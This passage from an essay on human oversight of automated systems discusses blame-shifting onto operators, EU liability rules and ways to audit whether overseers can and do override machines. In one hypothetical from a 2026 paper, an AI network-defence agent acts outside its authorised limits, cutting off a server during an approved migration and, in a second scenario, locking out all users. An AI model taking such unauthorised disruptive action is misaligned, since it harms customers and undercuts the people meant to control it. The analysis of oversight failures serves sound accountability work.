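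Smith then questions whether a machine that limits an attack differs from one that starts it. An advanced cluster munition releases smaller munitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target or, failing that, to destroy or deactivate itself. The pilot who drops the weapon starts the attack, and the software limits it. If the pilot attacks an area containing 100 vehicles and the software spares 97, the same three vehicles are destroyed as if the software had selected them itself. Smith suggests that Israel's Harpy, which flies a search pattern and dives into enemy radars, could be described either way. People who trust the software to spare anything that should not be hit may also attack more readily, leaving even more of the decision to the software.

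The two designs differ if the recognition software stops working. A weapon that attacks everything it has not excluded would then hit all 100 vehicles, while one that attacks only what it has positively identified would hit none. Under a law that only requires a human to start the attack, the first would be more acceptable. A better rule would depend on what the person knew about the targets that were hit and on what the weapon does when it can't identify a target.

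### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This can happen by accident or by design. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18 is a plausible example.

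JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, calls such an operator a "liability sponge". It argues that the law cannot expect people to step in at the moment a system fails, because long periods of smooth operation dull their attention. That goes a little too far, since the law can require a device that checks the operator's attention, as the rules for cars with driver assistance do, or require that the operator be given enough time to refocus.

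The operator's influence over the decision matters more than their title. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. In "trivial monitoring", the driver can only accept or reject one route. In "endpoint action", the driver chooses from several. In "involved interaction", the driver and the software work out the journey together. The paper argues that Articles 14 and 22 oversimplify these differences. It also finds that the more often a person contributes, the easier it is to explain the result but the harder it is to say who was responsible for it. An approver who can only say yes or no is easy to blame because the click is clearly recorded, but has the least influence on what the machine proposes.

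In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed more than forty such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. Green argued that these policies can make matters worse, because an agency can point to the human overseer to justify a flawed algorithm and to shift the blame when it goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

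Green's approach puts the burden of proof mainly on the new system, even though a flawed algorithm can still make fewer mistakes than the officials it advises. The approach is also less useful where nobody seriously proposes to do without the machine, as with missile defence.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share much of this diagnosis but put more weight on design. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which lawmakers add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the two will combine well. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, so their proposal does not depend on settling that question.

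They first want lawmakers to specify the human's role. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, treating the affected person with dignity, being accountable, and slowing the process down. Each role has different requirements. The Cleveland Clinic staff who granted every request for a duplicate blood test slowed the process down but did not correct errors. If a law requires "human oversight" without naming the role, it could produce the same kind of delay when lawmakers wanted expert review.

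Crootof and colleagues include railways among their examples of regulation that works. The Waterfall investigators took a similar approach when they examined the train's equipment, staff training and medical checks as well as the guard. A regulator could ask both whether to use a system, as Green does, and how to build it, as Crootof and colleagues do.

### Consent in seconds, silence and needless takeovers

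Suppose a bank employee approves an automated loan refusal after ten seconds, and the refusal is wrong. An employee with 400 cases in an eight-hour shift had 72 seconds for each and may fairly share the blame. But if the bank assigned 2,880 cases, it left only ten seconds for each. Legal responsibility should therefore depend first on the time, information and authority the approver had, and only then on the approval itself. The EDPS likewise warns that human involvement should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

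Britain's financial regulators took roughly this approach when they fined Citigroup for its controls. But approvers should still bear some responsibility, because people who never answer for what they approve have less reason to read it. The remote agent who wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus is hard to judge, because investigators have not established why the agent made the mistake.

When nobody responds, the person who set the default has in effect made the decision in advance. If software treats a timeout as an approval, as HiveMQ's does by default, its log could list someone as the approver who never approved anything. Records should show that the request timed out and who chose the default.

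Article 22 may also apply when nobody responds. If a loan refusal takes effect because an employee did not object in time, no human took part in the decision, so it looks like one based solely on automated processing. The same could be true if a system holds applications for approval and rejects those that expire unanswered, because this default protects the lender but still produces an automatic refusal.

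When a machine takes over needlessly, it displaces someone who was acting properly, so responsibility should start with whoever designed the trigger. EDPS describes the software on Boeing's 737 MAX that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would handle anything unusual, but they had too little information and training, and struggled to override the software. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots' formal power to override the software would be a poor reason to hold them responsible.

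In Europe, an injured person may soon have a clearer claim against the manufacturer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of negligence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, and a takeover system that met every regulation but misjudged one situation might not count as defective. The EU has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which might have helped with other claims, as AIhub notes.

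Several organisations can share the fault. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) imagine an AI agent that defends a company's network. The agent detects software renaming huge numbers of files on a server, mistakes this for an attack and cuts the server off, so customers lose a service. The renaming was part of an approved move to another system. A qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and the company could reverse the damage. They attribute the failure mainly to the company, which had not connected the agent to its schedule of planned changes, and partly to the supplier's testing and another firm's logs.

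### Measuring oversight

Kang and colleagues propose to make human oversight something an auditor can check. Their central quantity is

P = Pr(qualified override within the time limit | the system's mode and the moment)

An organisation would estimate P from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. After an incident, P enters a score for how strongly accountability points to the organisation that deployed the system:

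L = α·(action outside its authorised limits) + β·(1 − P) + γ·(safeguards broken)

The first and last brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. Suppose all three weights are 1. If P was 95% when the agent cut off the server, and the safeguards were otherwise in place, the incident scores 1.05. Almost all of that score comes from the agent acting during a planned change that its limits did not cover. In a second scenario, a clock error makes correct login codes fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out every user, and staff find out only afterwards. P is close to zero, so the score is at least 2.

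This is more useful than declaring that a human was in the loop, because it would reveal an override channel that nobody answers at night. Kang and colleagues present it as a way to organise evidence and say explicitly that it is not a formula for damages or a grant of immunity. They tested it only on the two invented scenarios.

The value of a hold depends on whether people intervene, but P measures only whether they could have, so it can be high even when people miss errors. Anthropic's testers could all have blocked the dangerous command, so a measure based on availability would have been close to 100%, but few of them blocked it.

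Averages can also hide the worst hours. If a company's remote staff are overwhelmed for five hours in a year and answer promptly the rest of the time, they are available for more than 99.9% of the year, but ambulances may be waiting during those five hours. Kang and colleagues partly address this by defining P for a particular moment. However, a company passes their audit if 95% of overrides happen within the limit, and the late 5% could all occur in one emergency. A regulator should ask for the result in the worst hour and in a drill that simulates one.

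*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tests closer to the approver's work. An organisation would plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, compare the typical review time with the time available, and rehearse stopping the system. It would also compare how often people override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. The paper treats an operator who never overrides a fallible machine as someone who is not reviewing.

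That inference needs a large enough sample. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, there is a 61% chance that 500 decisions contain no errors, so a perfect reviewer might have nothing to override. Over 5,000 decisions the chance falls to less than 1%, and a reviewer who still has no overrides should have to explain why. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight either, and recommends that auditors also study individual cases. Staff with a 5% refusal target could meet it by refusing good requests at random.

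Planted errors are the best of these measures because they come closest to estimating d, the share of harmful actions that an approver blocks. Many are needed for a precise estimate: if a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. They also have to be harmless if the reviewer misses them, as Anthropic's were, and realistic enough that reviewers can't tell they are tests. Reviewers who know that some requests are planted will probably pay more attention. That would inflate the result of a one-off inspection, but it is a benefit if the organisation plants errors all year.

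A court or regulator could use such figures without setting a fixed pass mark. A deployer that tested its approvers, found that they caught 10% of errors and changed nothing would have little excuse for blaming an approver who missed one. This could discourage companies from testing at all, so the law would have to require the tests and give regulators access to the results.
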